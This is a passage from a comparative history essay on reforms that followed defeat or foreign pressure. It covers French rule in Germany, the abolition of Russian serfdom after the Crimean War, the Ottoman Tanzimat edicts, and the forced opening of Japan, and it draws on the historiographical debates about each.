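In parts of western Germany, France itself carried out the reforms. It annexed the Rhineland and ruled other territories through satellite states, introducing its civil code and abolishing guilds and feudal privileges. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues used these territories to test whether reform imposed from outside can work. They divided Germany into 19 territories, eight of which had spent between 3 and 19 years under French rule. Because the French had chosen those eight for defence and ideology, not for their economic prospects, they treated the occupation as close to an experiment. They measured prosperity by urbanization, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

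West of the Elbe, each year of French rule was associated with an extra 0.63 percentage points of urbanization by 1900, or 12 points for the Rhineland's 19 years. The standard error is 0.41, so this estimate alone could be due to chance, but the estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are jointly significant at about the 5% level. Acemoglu and colleagues also built a reform index, which is the average number of years a territory had had each of four reforms: a civil code, the end of serfdom, agrarian reform and the end of the guilds. They used the length of French rule to predict the index, and the predicted index to explain urbanization. This method, instrumental variables, is meant to exclude the effect of reforms that a state chose for itself. One extra point on the index raised urbanization by 0.29 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.10, so having all four reforms ten years earlier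 would add about three points. The gains are significant in only some specifications, so the researchers are confident only that the reforms did no harm.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, rejected nearly all of this. They dropped serfdom from the index, since it had died out in practice in most of western Germany before the French came, and redated 31 of the remaining 57 entries. The averages for 1850 then looked very different:

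| Territories | Index by Acemoglu and colleagues | Index by Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Once under French rule | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Never under French rule, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Never under French rule, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Much of the gap comes from the civil code. Acemoglu and colleagues date it in eastern Prussia to 1900, when a common German code took effect. Kopsidis and Bromley date it to 1807, because the October Edict had much the same effect on the economy. For equality before the law, 1807 seems too early, because lords went on judging their former serfs for decades, but 1900 is certainly too late.

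Kopsidis and Bromley also object to the statistical method, which works only if longer French rule pushed reform consistently in one direction. On the original dates, the index rose by 0.74 a year in territories that France never ruled, 0.66 where it ruled for three years, 0.72 where it ruled for six and 1.00 where it ruled for nineteen. Reform was slightly slower in territories that France ruled briefly than in those it never ruled, because restored princes cancelled what the French had done. Kopsidis and Bromley also overstate how few Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, putting the share at 5% when their own population table gives about 14%.

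They attribute urban growth to coal instead. Of the three territories that became major coal producers by 1900, two had been under French rule. Acemoglu and colleagues had already rerun their analysis without the Ruhr coalfield. Their estimates were similar but no longer jointly significant, and the sample still included the coal-rich Rhineland. Edwards adds that western Prussia was more advanced than the east before the French arrived. He re-examined a 2019 study by Lecce and Ogliari, which had found that French rule helped Prussian counties that were culturally close to France. In wholly Catholic counties, the closest by their measure, French rule appeared to raise day labourers' wages by 15%. After Edwards controlled for how far east each county lay, it appeared to lower them by 17%. On this evidence, the economic benefit of the imposed reforms is unproven.

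The imposed reforms were not always the more generous ones for peasants, either. Kopsidis and Bromley point out that Napoleon let lords redefine feudal dues as ordinary property because he wanted troops and the nobility's support, which helped to preserve the dues in south-western Germany until 1848. After he fell, the fate of the reforms depended on who took over. In the Rhineland, people who had done well under French law fought to keep it, and Prussia, the new ruler, let them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed the agrarian reforms, and both sides in the dispute agree that lasting reforms came only in 1832–34.

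The dates that Acemoglu and colleagues collected also suggest roughly when Prussia would have abolished serfdom without its defeat at Jena. Baden abolished it in 1783, before the French Revolution. Mecklenburg-Schwerin, a land of great estates much like eastern Prussia, did so in 1820 and Saxony in 1832, and by 1834 no German territory still had serfdom. The comparison is imperfect because none of these states was isolated from Napoleon's wars or its neighbours' example. But it suggests that Prussian serfdom would probably have ended within a generation anyway, and that the defeat brought abolition forward by perhaps ten to twenty-five years.

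## Case history: Russia and the end of serfdom after the Crimean War

Russia lost much less in the Crimean War than Prussia had lost at Jena. No enemy army occupied its heartland, and it remained a great power. But the defeat ended its position as the strongest land power in Europe, which it had held since it beat Napoleon. Less than five years after the peace of March 1856, Alexander II abolished serfdom, which Catherine II, Alexander I and Nicholas I had all disliked but left in place.

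Until the Crimean War, serfdom had not obviously made Russia weak. It began as a way to support the tsars' servicemen, and Bartlett (2003) points out in *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* that it became entrenched over the same two centuries in which Russia rose from the margins of Europe to become one of its leading powers. Landlords answered for their peasants' taxes, supplied recruits and kept order in places where the state had hardly any officials. One defeat alone would not have outweighed that record, but some military men had a specific argument that serfdom now weakened the state.

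### An army that could not send its men home

When the state called for recruits, landlords and village communes chose which men to send, and they often chose troublemakers to get rid of them. From 1793 a recruit served for 25 years. Bartlett describes this as a civil death, since the man lost his family, usually including his wife, and his rights in the village. He also legally ceased to be a serf. These armies fought stubbornly, and because the men had lost touch with their villages, the government could safely use them against rebellious peasants.

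The system was expensive, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a state keeps 500,000 men under arms in peacetime, and ignore deaths. If each man serves for 25 years, the army takes 20,000 recruits a year, and the men it discharges are too old to be much use. If each serves for five years, it takes 100,000 a year. If it can also recall them for ten years afterwards, it has a million trained men living at home at little cost, and it can go to war with 1.5 million. A state with 25-year service can match that only with a far larger peacetime army. Russia kept the largest army in the world, and Stepanov, in *The debates about military budget at the ruling circles*, puts defence at a quarter to a third of its peacetime budget. He attributes the army's size to Russia's vast territory, long frontiers and slow mobilization, so serfdom was not the only reason.

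Russia could hardly copy the short-service system while it had serfs. Large numbers of trained men would have come home every year. If they remained free, conscription would gradually have emptied the estates of serfs, and if the state returned them to bondage, landlords would have had to control men who knew how to fight. In 1832 Nicholas I proposed that the army train recruits and then release them until their regiments needed them. According to Bartlett, the tsar's military advisers rejected the plan as impractical, harmful to the economy and a "threat to domestic tranquillity". Officials therefore thought a reserve dangerous two decades before the Crimean War, when nothing forced them to accept the danger.

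Dmitrii Miliutin, the general who later became war minister, believed that serfdom kept Russia from using its huge population and "discouraged the maintenance of a large trained reserve". *The Administrative and Social Reforms of Russia's Military, 1861-1874* (Anderson, 2010) cites the historian Bruce Menning for this account of his view. According to Bartlett's summary, Alfred Rieber, who edited Alexander II's letters to Prince Bariatinsky, the viceroy of the Caucasus, argues that the army's need for a reserve did more than anything else to make the tsar accept abolition.

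Russia did have some reserve. *Reform in the Russian Army, 1856–1861* (1984) notes that from 1834 most soldiers with 15 years' continuous service went on indefinite leave. The army could recall them for up to six weeks' training a year and in wartime, and it called up most of them for the Crimean War. But on the assumptions used above, 15 years' service followed by ten years' liability produces a reserve of only about 330,000, a third of what five years' service produces.

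### From the Moscow speech to the statutes

On 19 March 1856 by the Russian calendar, then twelve days behind the Western one, Alexander announced the peace in a manifesto that also expressed a vague hope for equal justice and secure enjoyment of the fruits of labour. Nobles suspected that he meant to free their serfs. On 30 March he told their marshals in Moscow that serf-owning could not continue unchanged, and that it was "better to begin to destroy serfdom from above" than to wait until it began to destroy itself from below. Lynch's *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861* includes the less famous sentence that followed, in which the tsar asked the nobles to work out how to do it. The words usually quoted appeal to the nobles' fear of revolt and do not mention the army.

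*The Government and the Great Reforms of the 1860s* (Zakharova, 1991) traces how the emancipation law was prepared. The work began in the old manner, with a secret committee that met in the Winter Palace in January 1857. In November and December the tsar signed instructions inviting the nobles of each province to form committees and draft proposals. The instructions promised the peasants only "an improvement in life", but the accompanying papers made clear that this meant the end of personal bondage. Most nobles held back at first, but by early 1859, 46 provincial committees with about 1,500 members were at work, and some of their meetings ended in brawls.

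The hardest question was whether the peasants should get land. In the spring of 1858 the government leaned towards freeing them without any, and it withdrew a journal that had printed an article in favour of letting them buy their fields. General Yakov Rostovtsev, whom the tsar trusted completely, then spent six months studying the problem and changed his mind. He explained why in four letters to the tsar, and on 4 December 1858 Alexander approved a programme that would turn serfs into owners, over the objections of most of the committee in charge. From February 1859 Rostovtsev chaired the Editing Commissions, which had a majority of liberal officials and drafted the law.

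Alexander refused to force any landlord to sell and was slow to take sides in public. According to Daniel Field's *The End of Serfdom*, he openly committed to the reformers' terms only at the final stage, when the draft reached the State Council. Until then, serf-owners could still hope that he would prefer their terms.

### What the serfs received

The statutes of 19 February 1861 (3 March in the Western calendar) gave the landlords' serfs their personal freedom at once. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) explain in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion* that peasants had a right to buy their houses and garden plots, but each landlord decided whether to sell the fields. Until he sold them, the peasants were "temporarily obligated" and could farm the land in return for money dues at about the old level or labour at a reduced one. If both sides agreed, peasants could instead take a quarter of the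 maximum allotment free and owe nothing more.

If a landlord sold land to his peasants, the state paid him most of the price (80%, according to Lynch) and the peasants repaid the state over 49 years. The whole village was liable for the redemption payments, and no one could leave the commune without paying off their own share. The government dropped a plan to subsidize the payments after a banking crisis in 1859. According to David Moon's *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia*, Nicholas II wrote off the remaining debt from 1 January 1907. The former serfs, or more often their children and grandchildren, had regained the right to move freely only in 1906.

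Peasants also lost land that they had farmed before 1861. The law set a maximum allotment, and landlords could cut off any land a village held above it. Noble opposition had lowered this maximum in most fertile regions during the drafting. Landlords also drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and dues, and many used them to keep the best soil or move peasants onto different land. The government appointed "peace arbitrators" to check the charters, but they were nobles, and their neighbours could make life hard for the conscientious ones. Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator in Tula province, wrote that people there wanted to thrash him. At the start of 1863, 73,195 charters were in force, and peasants had not signed about half of them.

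*The optimality of the option of abolishing serfdom in Russia* (Zakharov, Volkov and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the state gained most from these terms and that peasants lost more than landowners. It identifies the resulting shortage of peasant land as one of the main causes of the revolutions of the early twentieth century. Still, no later tsar restored serfdom, and the peasants' legal position had changed more than their economic one. Peasants could now run their own village and district affairs and sit on juries, though the courts could still sentence them to flogging.

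### What the reform did to unrest

Alexander had told the nobles that reform would prevent revolt. Finkel and colleagues tested this with a chronicle that Soviet historians had compiled from police, ministry and estate archives. They coded 3,775 disturbances between 1851 and 1871 and analyzed 3,615 of them, from 45 provinces. Slightly less than half of Russia's peasants lived on state or royal family land, and the 1861 statutes did not directly affect them. Finkel and colleagues therefore compared the change in disturbances among former serfs with the change among these other peasants. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in record-keeping.

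Their main results, shown below, are changes in the expected number of disturbances per province per year compared with 1851–60. Refusals include withholding labour or dues and rejecting the terms of liberation.

| Disturbance and period | Former serfs | State and royal peasants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 1861–62 | +8.35 | −0.04 |
| Refusals, 1863–71 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Theft and violence, 1861–62 | +1.94 | −0.04 |
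| Theft and violence, 1863–71 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Refusals by former serfs rose by 720% in the two years after the statutes, and the army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. Officials may have watched former serfs more closely than state peasants in those years, partly because the peace arbitrators were there to report trouble, which would exaggerate the difference in recorded unrest. When Finkel and colleagues used only one archive, made up mainly of political police records, they found fewer events but the same pattern. Comparing 1861–62 with only the three previous years, when the interior ministry was already reporting to the tsar more often, reduced the estimate by about 20%.

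Of 387 disturbances over liberation, 350 were protests against its terms. These protests were more common where the soil was fertile and land was more valuable. Across provinces, a change from no fertile soil to entirely fertile soil went with about 2.2 more of them per 100,000 serfs (standard error 1.1). Many peasants could not believe that the tsar had meant to take land from them, and a rumour spread that a second, genuine manifesto would follow. After 1862 disturbances fell to roughly their old level, but they were larger and more likely to bring in troops.

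The reform therefore failed, at least in the short run, to achieve the purpose Alexander gave in public. He may still have been sincere, fearing revolt but misjudging what the peasants would accept. The failure shows how much a government can lose by leaving a reform to the people who oppose it.

### Why Alexander II acted

*Reform in the Russian Army, 1856–1861* opens by saying that historians all agree that humiliation in the Crimea led directly to emancipation. They agree much less about how it did so. Zakharov and colleagues call defeat the main cause because it made the ruling circle see how far Russia had fallen behind and fear for its status as a great power. The war had also ruined the state's finances. Zakharova reports that the total deficit rose from 52 million to 307 million rubles between 1853 and 1856, and that the tsar and his senior officials learned the true financial position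 only in January 1857.

Frederick Kagan, a historian of Nicholas I's army, doubts that the defeat discredited the old regime, because he thinks Russia fought fairly well in very bad conditions. Bartlett replies that Kagan's own work shows the government hiding the army's weakness behind a display of strength. If so, the defeat made that weakness public. Even then, this may not have had to lead to emancipation, since a beaten army may need only better rifles and railways.

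Soviet historians put more weight on the peasants. They described the late 1850s as a "revolutionary situation", and Sofronenko's *Krestyanskaya reforma v Rossii 1861 goda* (1954), a Soviet edition of the statutes for law students, traced the reform to economic and social conditions in the 1840s and 1850s. Disturbances rose almost 2.5-fold in the later 1850s, by the count that Zakharov and colleagues use. In 1858–59 peasants across most of central Russia refused to buy alcohol at increased prices, and the organization behind this boycott may have frightened the government more than riots did. The best evidence for this explanation, cited by Finkel and colleagues, is the tsar's private reactions to his committee's reports. These reactions show that he feared a spontaneous peasant revolution, and in private he did not need to impress anybody, as he did in Moscow.

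The rise in disturbances is weaker evidence than it looks. The interior ministry began to send the tsar more frequent reports on the peasants in March 1858, and Finkel and colleagues suspect that Soviet compilers searched the years before 1861 more eagerly than others. Much of the unrest also came from the war, through heavier conscription and false rumours that serfs who joined the militia would go free. Peasants had also been rising for decades. Official records cited by Lynch list 712 risings from 1826 to 1854, about 25 a year. Nicholas I feared revolt too, but he saw it as a reason to leave serfdom alone. In 1842 he told his Council of State that serfdom was an obvious evil but that attacking it would be more harmful, citing the fury of the masses. Fear of revolt therefore cannot explain why his son decided otherwise unless something else had changed.

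W. Bruce Lincoln argues that much of the work behind the reform must have begun in the bureaucracy under Nicholas I. Officials had taken far longer over much simpler measures in the previous century, so he reasons that they could not have gathered the necessary knowledge and drafted such complex legislation in the five years after the war. Nicholas's government certainly studied the question. Andreeva and Korsakova (2015), in *K istorii krestyanskogo voprosa v Rossii*, publish an anonymous plan for freeing the serfs with the tsar's own notes in the margins. Nicholas also improved the position of the state peasants from 1837, and in the late 1840s he regulated what serfs owed their landlords in part of Ukraine.

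Lincoln's argument explains how the government could produce a workable law, and earlier discussion among officials explains the same thing in the Prussian case. But the same kind of official had worked under Nicholas for years without getting serfdom abolished. The officials also had not settled everything in advance, since the government changed its position on land as late as the autumn of 1858.

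The effects of the defeat are hard to separate from those of the change of ruler. Shevyrev observes in *The Thaw of 1855–1857* that the two overlapped because Nicholas's death and the end of the war came so close together. Alexander II was more open to reform than his father, and his brother Konstantin and his aunt Elena Pavlovna gathered reforming officials around them and kept pressing him to act. He might have freed the serfs even if Russia had won the war, but this is less likely given that three rulers before him had wanted to change serfdom and found that they could manage without doing so.

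### Dates that do not fit

If the reserve argument is right, Russia should have built a reserve soon after it freed the serfs, and military men should have pressed for emancipation. The evidence fits neither expectation well. Miliutin became war minister only in November 1861, months after the emancipation statutes, and according to the preface to his memoirs, *Vospominaniya* (2006), he had spent 1856–60 as chief of staff in the Caucasus, far from the drafting committees. *From the Crimean War to Military Reforms* (2023) describes an army that took only isolated measures between 1856 and 1862. The government did shorten active service in September 1859, after it had decided to end serfdom but before it did so.

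Russia did not adopt universal service, with a shorter term and a larger trained reserve, until 1874. Anderson attributes the delay largely to nobles and generals whose privileges Miliutin threatened, since the new law extended the draft lottery to every social estate. He also credits Prussia with reviving the debate, so a foreign rival seems to have influenced the conscription law more directly than it influenced emancipation. The need for a reserve probably did not determine the timing of emancipation in 1861, since universal service came thirteen years later. It may still have been a reason for emancipation, because a government can remove an obstacle to a reform well before it is ready to carry the reform out.

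The argument also does not explain why peasants were allowed to buy their fields, since a landless labourer can serve in a reserve as well as a smallholder can. Zakharova attributes that decision to the reformers' wish to avoid a proletariat and the upheavals that had shaken western and central Europe. Military needs may have made emancipation look necessary, but fear of the peasants did more to shape its terms.

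Russia's victory over Napoleon had not helped the serfs. He reached Moscow in 1812, and the army that drove him out of Russia consisted overwhelmingly of peasants. If a state's need for its people's cooperation were enough to win them rights, the serfs should have gained something then. Bartlett's explanation is that a country that had just defeated Napoleon had no pressing reason to change what had worked. Zakharov and colleagues agree that a run of victories in the first half of the century worked against abolition. Defeat seems to have mattered more than war itself, though the Ottoman Empire, which was on the winning side in the Crimea, issued its own reform edict in 1856.

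The Baltic provinces are the main exception, because there a tsar ended serfdom without a defeat. Between 1816 and 1819, when Russian power was at its height, the serfs of what are now Estonia and Latvia gained their personal freedom with Alexander I's support. They received no land, so they remained dependent on their former lords as hired labourers. The reform covered only a few provinces and took little from the landlords. The officials who favoured landless emancipation in the spring of 1858 were proposing much the same for the rest of the empire. Without the Crimean War, Russia might eventually have extended the Baltic model province by province, and its serfs would have become free later and with even less land.

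## Case history: the Ottoman Tanzimat

Both military defeat and dependence on allies pushed the Ottoman Empire to reform. In June 1839 it lost a battle so badly that the dynasty itself was in danger. That November Sultan Abdülmecid issued the edict that opened the Tanzimat ("reorganizations"), the reform period that lasted until 1876. The empire also reformed after ending the Crimean War on the winning side, because it had won with the help of Britain and France, which wanted something in return. In February 1856, a few weeks before the peace, the sultan promised equal treatment to his subjects of every religion.

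The power that defeated the Ottomans in 1839 was formally one of their own provinces. Muhammad Ali governed Egypt in the sultan's name, but he had his own army and policy, and in 1831 he sent his son Ibrahim to seize Syria. As Anscombe (2010) recounts in *Islam and the Age of Ottoman Reform*, Ibrahim destroyed an Ottoman army at Konya late in 1832 and left Istanbul defenceless. Sultan Mahmud II then allied himself with Russia, the enemy his Muslim subjects hated most. In 1839 Mahmud went to war with Egypt again, and Ibrahim beat his army at Nezib. Mahmud died before the news reached him, the Ottoman fleet defected to Egypt, and Abdülmecid came to the throne at sixteen.

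### The edict of Gülhane

On 3 November 1839 the foreign minister, Mustafa Reşid Pasha, read the Gülhane edict aloud. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gülhane Imperial Edict (1839)*, his audience included the sultan, the leaders of the Greek, Armenian and Jewish communities, and the foreign ambassadors. The sultan promised that nobody would be put to death without a public trial and that the innocent heirs of a criminal would keep the family's property. A fixed tax, paid by everyone according to their means, would replace tax farming, under which the state handed a whole district to a contractor who lived off what he could collect. Each locality would supply its fair share of recruits, who would serve only four or five years because lifelong service drove men to despair and depopulated the countryside. These guarantees covered subjects "of whatever religion or sect".

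Some of the reasons in the edict, which anayasa.gen.tr publishes in English as *The Rescript of Gülhane*, are ones Kant expected of a prudent ruler: people who fear for their property take no interest in the public good, and a state cannot pay its armies without regular taxes. But the edict also attributes the empire's decline to 150 years of neglecting the sacred law.

The ministers behind the edict had a personal interest in it, because a sultan could execute his officials and seize their estates. Bailey, in *Reform as Good Policy, 1839-1841*, notes that Reşid had been careful about what he told Mahmud, knowing the fate of overzealous advisers. The political elite had something to gain from this reform, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model it blocks reform because it stands to lose.

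### A gesture to Europe or a vow to Muslims

Bailey reads the edict as a bid for foreign help. France favoured Muhammad Ali and Russia might use the crisis to tighten its hold on the sultan, so Britain was the obvious protector. Reşid had gone to London to seek an alliance against Egypt, and a memorandum of 12 August 1839, in the handwriting of the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, records Reşid's views. It describes reform as a chance for the sultan's ministers to win the goodwill of the European powers. It also closely resembles the edict, including in its remarks on the empire's geography, its fertile soil and the intelligence of its people. Two days after the proclamation, Reşid wrote to the Austrian envoy that he hoped the friendly powers would see it as a new reason for closer ties.

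Reşid was talking to people whose help he needed, so these documents are better evidence of what he thought would appeal to them than of what he wanted. They also don't show that the British gave him the idea. He had talked about reform with the diplomat Stratford Canning in 1832, and when he outlined his plans to the British ambassador, Lord Ponsonby, in 1838, Ponsonby showed little enthusiasm.

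The historian Butrus Abu-Manneh spent decades arguing that the edict had Islamic and domestic roots. The obituary *Şeriat, Tarikat, Tanzimat* (Kırmızı 2019) summarizes his argument. Mahmud's harsh rule had earned him the name "infidel sultan", and many Muslims had come to prefer Muhammad Ali, who had recovered Mecca and Medina for the empire. Abdülmecid had to win them back, so he promised to govern by the sacred law. Abu-Manneh found no sentence in the edict that contradicted that law. He traced its language to the Naqshbandi-Khalidi order, a Sufi brotherhood strict about religious law, whose followers included the young sultan's mother and several of his tutors.

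Anscombe builds on this reading with evidence about Muslim opinion. Shortly before Mahmud died, the British consul in Salonika asked Albanian notables whether the sultan could raise 30,000 men against Muhammad Ali. They answered that he could have 100,000 against a foreign power but not a single regiment against the governor of Egypt. After the edict, soldiers began deserting from the Egyptian side to the sultan's, and Ibrahim's position in Syria collapsed in 1840. The edict does not fully explain the collapse, because Britain was also acting against him. Rodkey's *Palmerston's Policy for the Rejuvenation of Turkey, 1839-1841* (1929) gives Palmerston a leading role in the settlement that returned Syria to the sultan.

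Abu-Manneh's reading leaves out Europe but still involves rivalry, because in it the sultan was competing for followers with a ruler his subjects preferred, who had just defeated him in war. If the edict was meant for European liberals, it should have offered Christians equality, whereas if it was meant for discontented Muslims, it should have offered protection from arbitrary officials. Anscombe argues that the Gülhane edict did not promise legal equality, and the text supports him. It gives everyone the same security of life, honour and property, but it does not mention equal access to office or equal standing in court. Ponsonby praised it to Palmerston partly because it "infringes no right or privilege of any". Although the British liked the edict, its contents suit a Muslim audience better.

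### The edict of 1856

Foreign sponsorship is much easier to prove for the 1856 edict. Davison (1963), in *The Hatt-i Humayun of 1856 and the Climate of Its Reception*, describes the negotiations. Throughout January, Canning, now Lord Stratford de Redcliffe and British ambassador, met his French and Austrian colleagues and the two leading Ottoman ministers, Ali Pasha and Fuad Pasha. The three powers wanted the text finished before the peace conference opened in Paris, so that Russia would have no say in it. They had originally wanted guarantees specifically for Christians. Ali objected that these would infringe the sultan's sovereignty, and the diplomats turned to reforms for all his subjects. The edict's universal language therefore owes something to Ottoman resistance as well as to European demands.

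Abdülmecid's *Hatt-ı Hümâyun*, as Europeans called the edict of 18 February, went well beyond its predecessor:

| Subject | Edict of 1839 | Edict of 1856 |
|---|---|---|
| Life | No execution without a public trial | The same guarantee, and an end to torture |
| Property | Free use, and no confiscation from innocent heirs | The same guarantee, and a right for foreigners to own land once their governments had agreed terms |
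| Taxation | Fixed taxes according to means, and no tax farming | The same taxes for every class and religion, with tax farming to end gradually |
| Non-Muslims | Equal security of life, honour and property | Equal access to public office and state schools, equal weight as witnesses in mixed courts, and equal liability to military service |

It also banned insulting terms for any religious group. It did not mention the Koran or the sacred law, an omission that Davison considers psychologically dangerous.

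In return, the Treaty of Paris in March recognized the empire as a member of the European state system and guaranteed its territory. This was an early use of what later became the standard of civilization, the test of laws and institutions that Western powers applied before treating a state as an equal. The treaty also mentioned the edict but denied the powers any right to interfere on the basis of it. Fuad argued that the government had kept the details of Ottoman reform out of the treaty by issuing the edict.

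### Apostasy, slavery and military service

The dispute over apostasy, which Ottoman judges could punish with death, shows how a government can change its practice without changing the law. In August 1843 the Ottoman government executed an Armenian of about twenty in Istanbul, who had declared himself a Muslim out of fear and then returned to Christianity. Canning reported the case in the first despatch of the House of Lords' *Correspondence Relating to Executions in Turkey for Apostacy from Islamism*. A Greek was also executed near Bursa. In January 1844 the British foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, warned that if the Ottoman government would not change, Britain might have to look forward to the day when "the force of circumstances" brought the change about, or even help to bring that day closer. His warning appears in the published papers beside *M. Guizot to Count Ste. Aulaire*, a French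 letter on the case. The Ottoman state had needed foreign help to survive in 1840 and could not easily ignore the warning.

The sultan protested. *Lord Cowley to the Earl of Aberdeen*, sent from Paris, reports that Reşid had complained strongly of interference in the empire's internal affairs. The Ottoman government then drafted a statement that the law on apostates could not be changed, but that it would prevent the execution of Christians who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity. The British refused to accept this, according to *Sir Stratford Canning to the Earl of Aberdeen*. The final declaration of 21 March, quoted in Wikiwand's *Edict of Toleration (1844)*, committed the government to take "effectual measures" to prevent the execution of "the Christian who is an apostate". It repealed no law, and its wording did not clearly protect people born Muslim.

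A note attached to the edict of 1856 repeated the promise in broader terms. In August 1862, according to Hansard, Stratford raised two cases of persecution at Angora (now Ankara) in the House of Lords. One concerned a Muslim who had professed Christianity openly for eight months, which he probably could not have done twenty years earlier.

British pressure also helped produce the measures against the slave trade. Abdülmecid closed the public slave market in Istanbul in the winter of 1846–47. *Abolition of Slave Market in Turkey*, an April 1847 report in the American abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, described the closure as "not the abolition of Slavery". In 1857 the empire banned the trade in enslaved Africans but not the trade in people from the Caucasus, and slavery itself stayed legal. Enforcement was also patchy. Qatar Digital Library's *Measures for the Suppression of the Trade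 in Enslaved Persons* describes British naval officers who were supposed to stop slave ships under the Ottoman flag but could not cite the relevant secret treaty.

The historian Ehud Toledano attributes the ban to sustained diplomatic pressure. *Fighting the Minor Evils*, an article on Ottoman abolitionism, reviews the long-standing view behind this explanation, which is that the empire never had an abolitionist movement of its own. Ottoman rulers had freed slaves before, but for other reasons. For example, *So novel in its character from any thing known* traces an order by Mahmud II to free Greek captives to an old custom of releasing foreign prisoners after a war, a custom "not itself opposed to slavery".

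Salma Hargal's 2024 article *How Slaves Claimed Their Manumission in Ottoman Libya After Slave Trade Prohibition* (abstract reprinted in Silphium Gatherer 2024) disputes the idea that the government acted in Libya only when Britain pushed it. The best evidence against that idea is what officials did after the 1857 ban on the slave trade. According to the article, traffickers went on bringing hundreds of West Africans to Tripoli and Benghazi, but local authorities made it easier for slaves to gain their freedom, and Istanbul gave the freed people some support. A government that wanted only to satisfy the British could have done no more than try to block the trade at the ports. So although British pressure may explain why the ban came in 1857, the good it did may be due to Ottoman officials.

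Military equality failed because almost nobody wanted it. During the Crimean War, under allied pressure, the government abolished the tax that non-Muslims paid in place of military service and opened the army to them. Davison reports that hostility on both sides made this unworkable. Christians did not want a burden that Turks evaded when they could, and the edict of 1856 let anyone buy an exemption. One contemporary, Benoit Brunswik, claimed that the government feared arming Christians and told their patriarchs to object, but Davison thinks the Christians had enough reasons of their own for refusing. Anscombe points out that, in practice, the empire drew all its military strength from Muslims until its end.

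Taxes did not change as promised either. The edict of 1856 had to renew the 1839 pledge to end tax farming. The Turkish peasant was no better off than the ordinary Christian and also had to serve five years in the army. Davison observes that the peasant had no treaty, foreign power or patriarch to protect him, and that Europe hardly knew how he lived. Foreign pressure therefore did less for him than for the groups foreigners noticed.

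### The price of foreign sponsors

In 1812 Prussia had given Jews civil equality and the duty of military service at the same time. Ottoman Christians gained equality without serving, and Muslims who had just fought Russia in the name of their faith could ask what they had fought for. Some called the day of the proclamation a day of weeping. The empire's chief religious authority remarked pointedly that British and French troops were camped around Istanbul. Reşid, who was out of office and jealous of his former pupils Ali and Fuad, attacked the edict as a list of concessions. He thought it ended the distinction between rulers and ruled too quickly and that the way the ministers had drafted it harmed the state's independence, and he predicted violence. Meanwhile he seems to have told his European friends that the edict did not go far enough.

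Some Christians also opposed the reforms. Greek clergy, who ranked first among the non-Muslims, disliked being put on the same level as Jews, and several churches stood to lose control of their own finances. Bulgarians were pleased because they hoped to escape the Greek bishops.

Riots followed in several provinces. In June 1858 a crowd in Jeddah, the port of Mecca, killed the British and French consular representatives and about twenty other people, and British warships later shelled the town. In July 1860 rioters in Damascus killed thousands of Christians. The edict was not the only cause, since a quarrel over a ship's flag helped set off the Jeddah massacre and a civil war in nearby Mount Lebanon helped set off the one in Damascus. But in both places the rioters attacked people they associated with European power. Anscombe thinks the government had learned from Mahmud's failures and scaled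 back its plans for equality to avoid losing Muslim support.

Davison believes that a series of smaller measures would have achieved more and caused less resentment. Because everyone knew that European powers had pressed for the edict, Christians looked to Europe to enforce it rather than to the Ottoman government. Muslims complained about its concessions, while Christians and Europeans complained that nobody was carrying it out. A Turk who favoured reform told the English visitor Nassau Senior that the "silly false move" might have set the reformers back twenty years. Foreign powers could also decide who governed. In July 1857, French pressure on the sultan drove Reşid from office in a dispute over Romania, according to Davison's *Reform in the Ottoman Empire, 1856-1876* (1963).

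It is hard to say whether the reforms would have had more support without foreign involvement, because many Muslims objected to equality itself. The earlier Gülhane edict was received more calmly, but it offered Muslims a lot and took almost nothing from them. In 1856 the government changed both the sponsor and the content, so comparing the two edicts does not show which change caused the stronger opposition.

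By the 1870s some reformers were trying to justify reform without appealing to foreign authority. The New Ottomans, and after them the statesman Midhat Pasha, argued that elections and representative government were part of Islam's original teaching. In December 1876 a new sultan, Abdülhamid II, proclaimed a constitution with a parliament, though he did so on the day the European powers opened a conference in Istanbul to demand reforms in the Balkans. Russia went to war the following spring and won. In February 1878, with Russian troops close to the capital, Abdülhamid dismissed the parliament and suspended the constitution for thirty years. The defeat helped him recover power that an earlier sultan had agreed to limit after the defeat of 1839. In the peace treaty signed at Berlin that summer, the European powers required religious liberty and protection for the Armenians, whom the empire's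 rulers would kill en masse in its last decade, but they did not ask Abdülhamid to restore the parliament.

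## Case history: Japan after its forced opening

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy took four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun, the hereditary military ruler who governed in the emperor's name, had kept almost all Westerners out, but he had no fleet that could stop Perry's. In 1858 his government signed trade treaties with the United States, Britain and three other powers. The treaties fixed Japan's import duties and gave foreigners extraterritoriality, as Western treaties with China, Siam and the Ottoman Empire also did.

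The shogunate did not consider extraterritoriality a great loss. Japan Society's *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, a review of a book on those courts, explains that the shogunate wanted as little to do with foreigners as possible. If consuls were responsible for their own nationals, there would be fewer incidents that might bring a foreign fleet. The British knew little about Japanese law, but they must have realised that torture of suspects was common and that the rules differed from one lord's domain to the next.

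The shogun's full title named him as the general who subdues barbarians, and he had visibly failed to do so. Samurai, the hereditary warriors, turned against him, above all in the south-western domains of Satsuma and Chōshū. They wanted to restore the emperor's authority and expel the foreigners. Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864, which persuaded their leaders that expulsion was impossible. They still overthrew the shogunate in 1868, in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. Once in power, according to *Life and Letters of Joseph Hardy Neesima*, a biography of a Japanese educator, they dropped the plan to expel foreigners and openly advocated making Japan more European. Fear of foreign fleets had discredited the old government about as thoroughly as a defeat like Jena or Sevastopol would have, though Japan had not suffered one.

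### An army and a tax base

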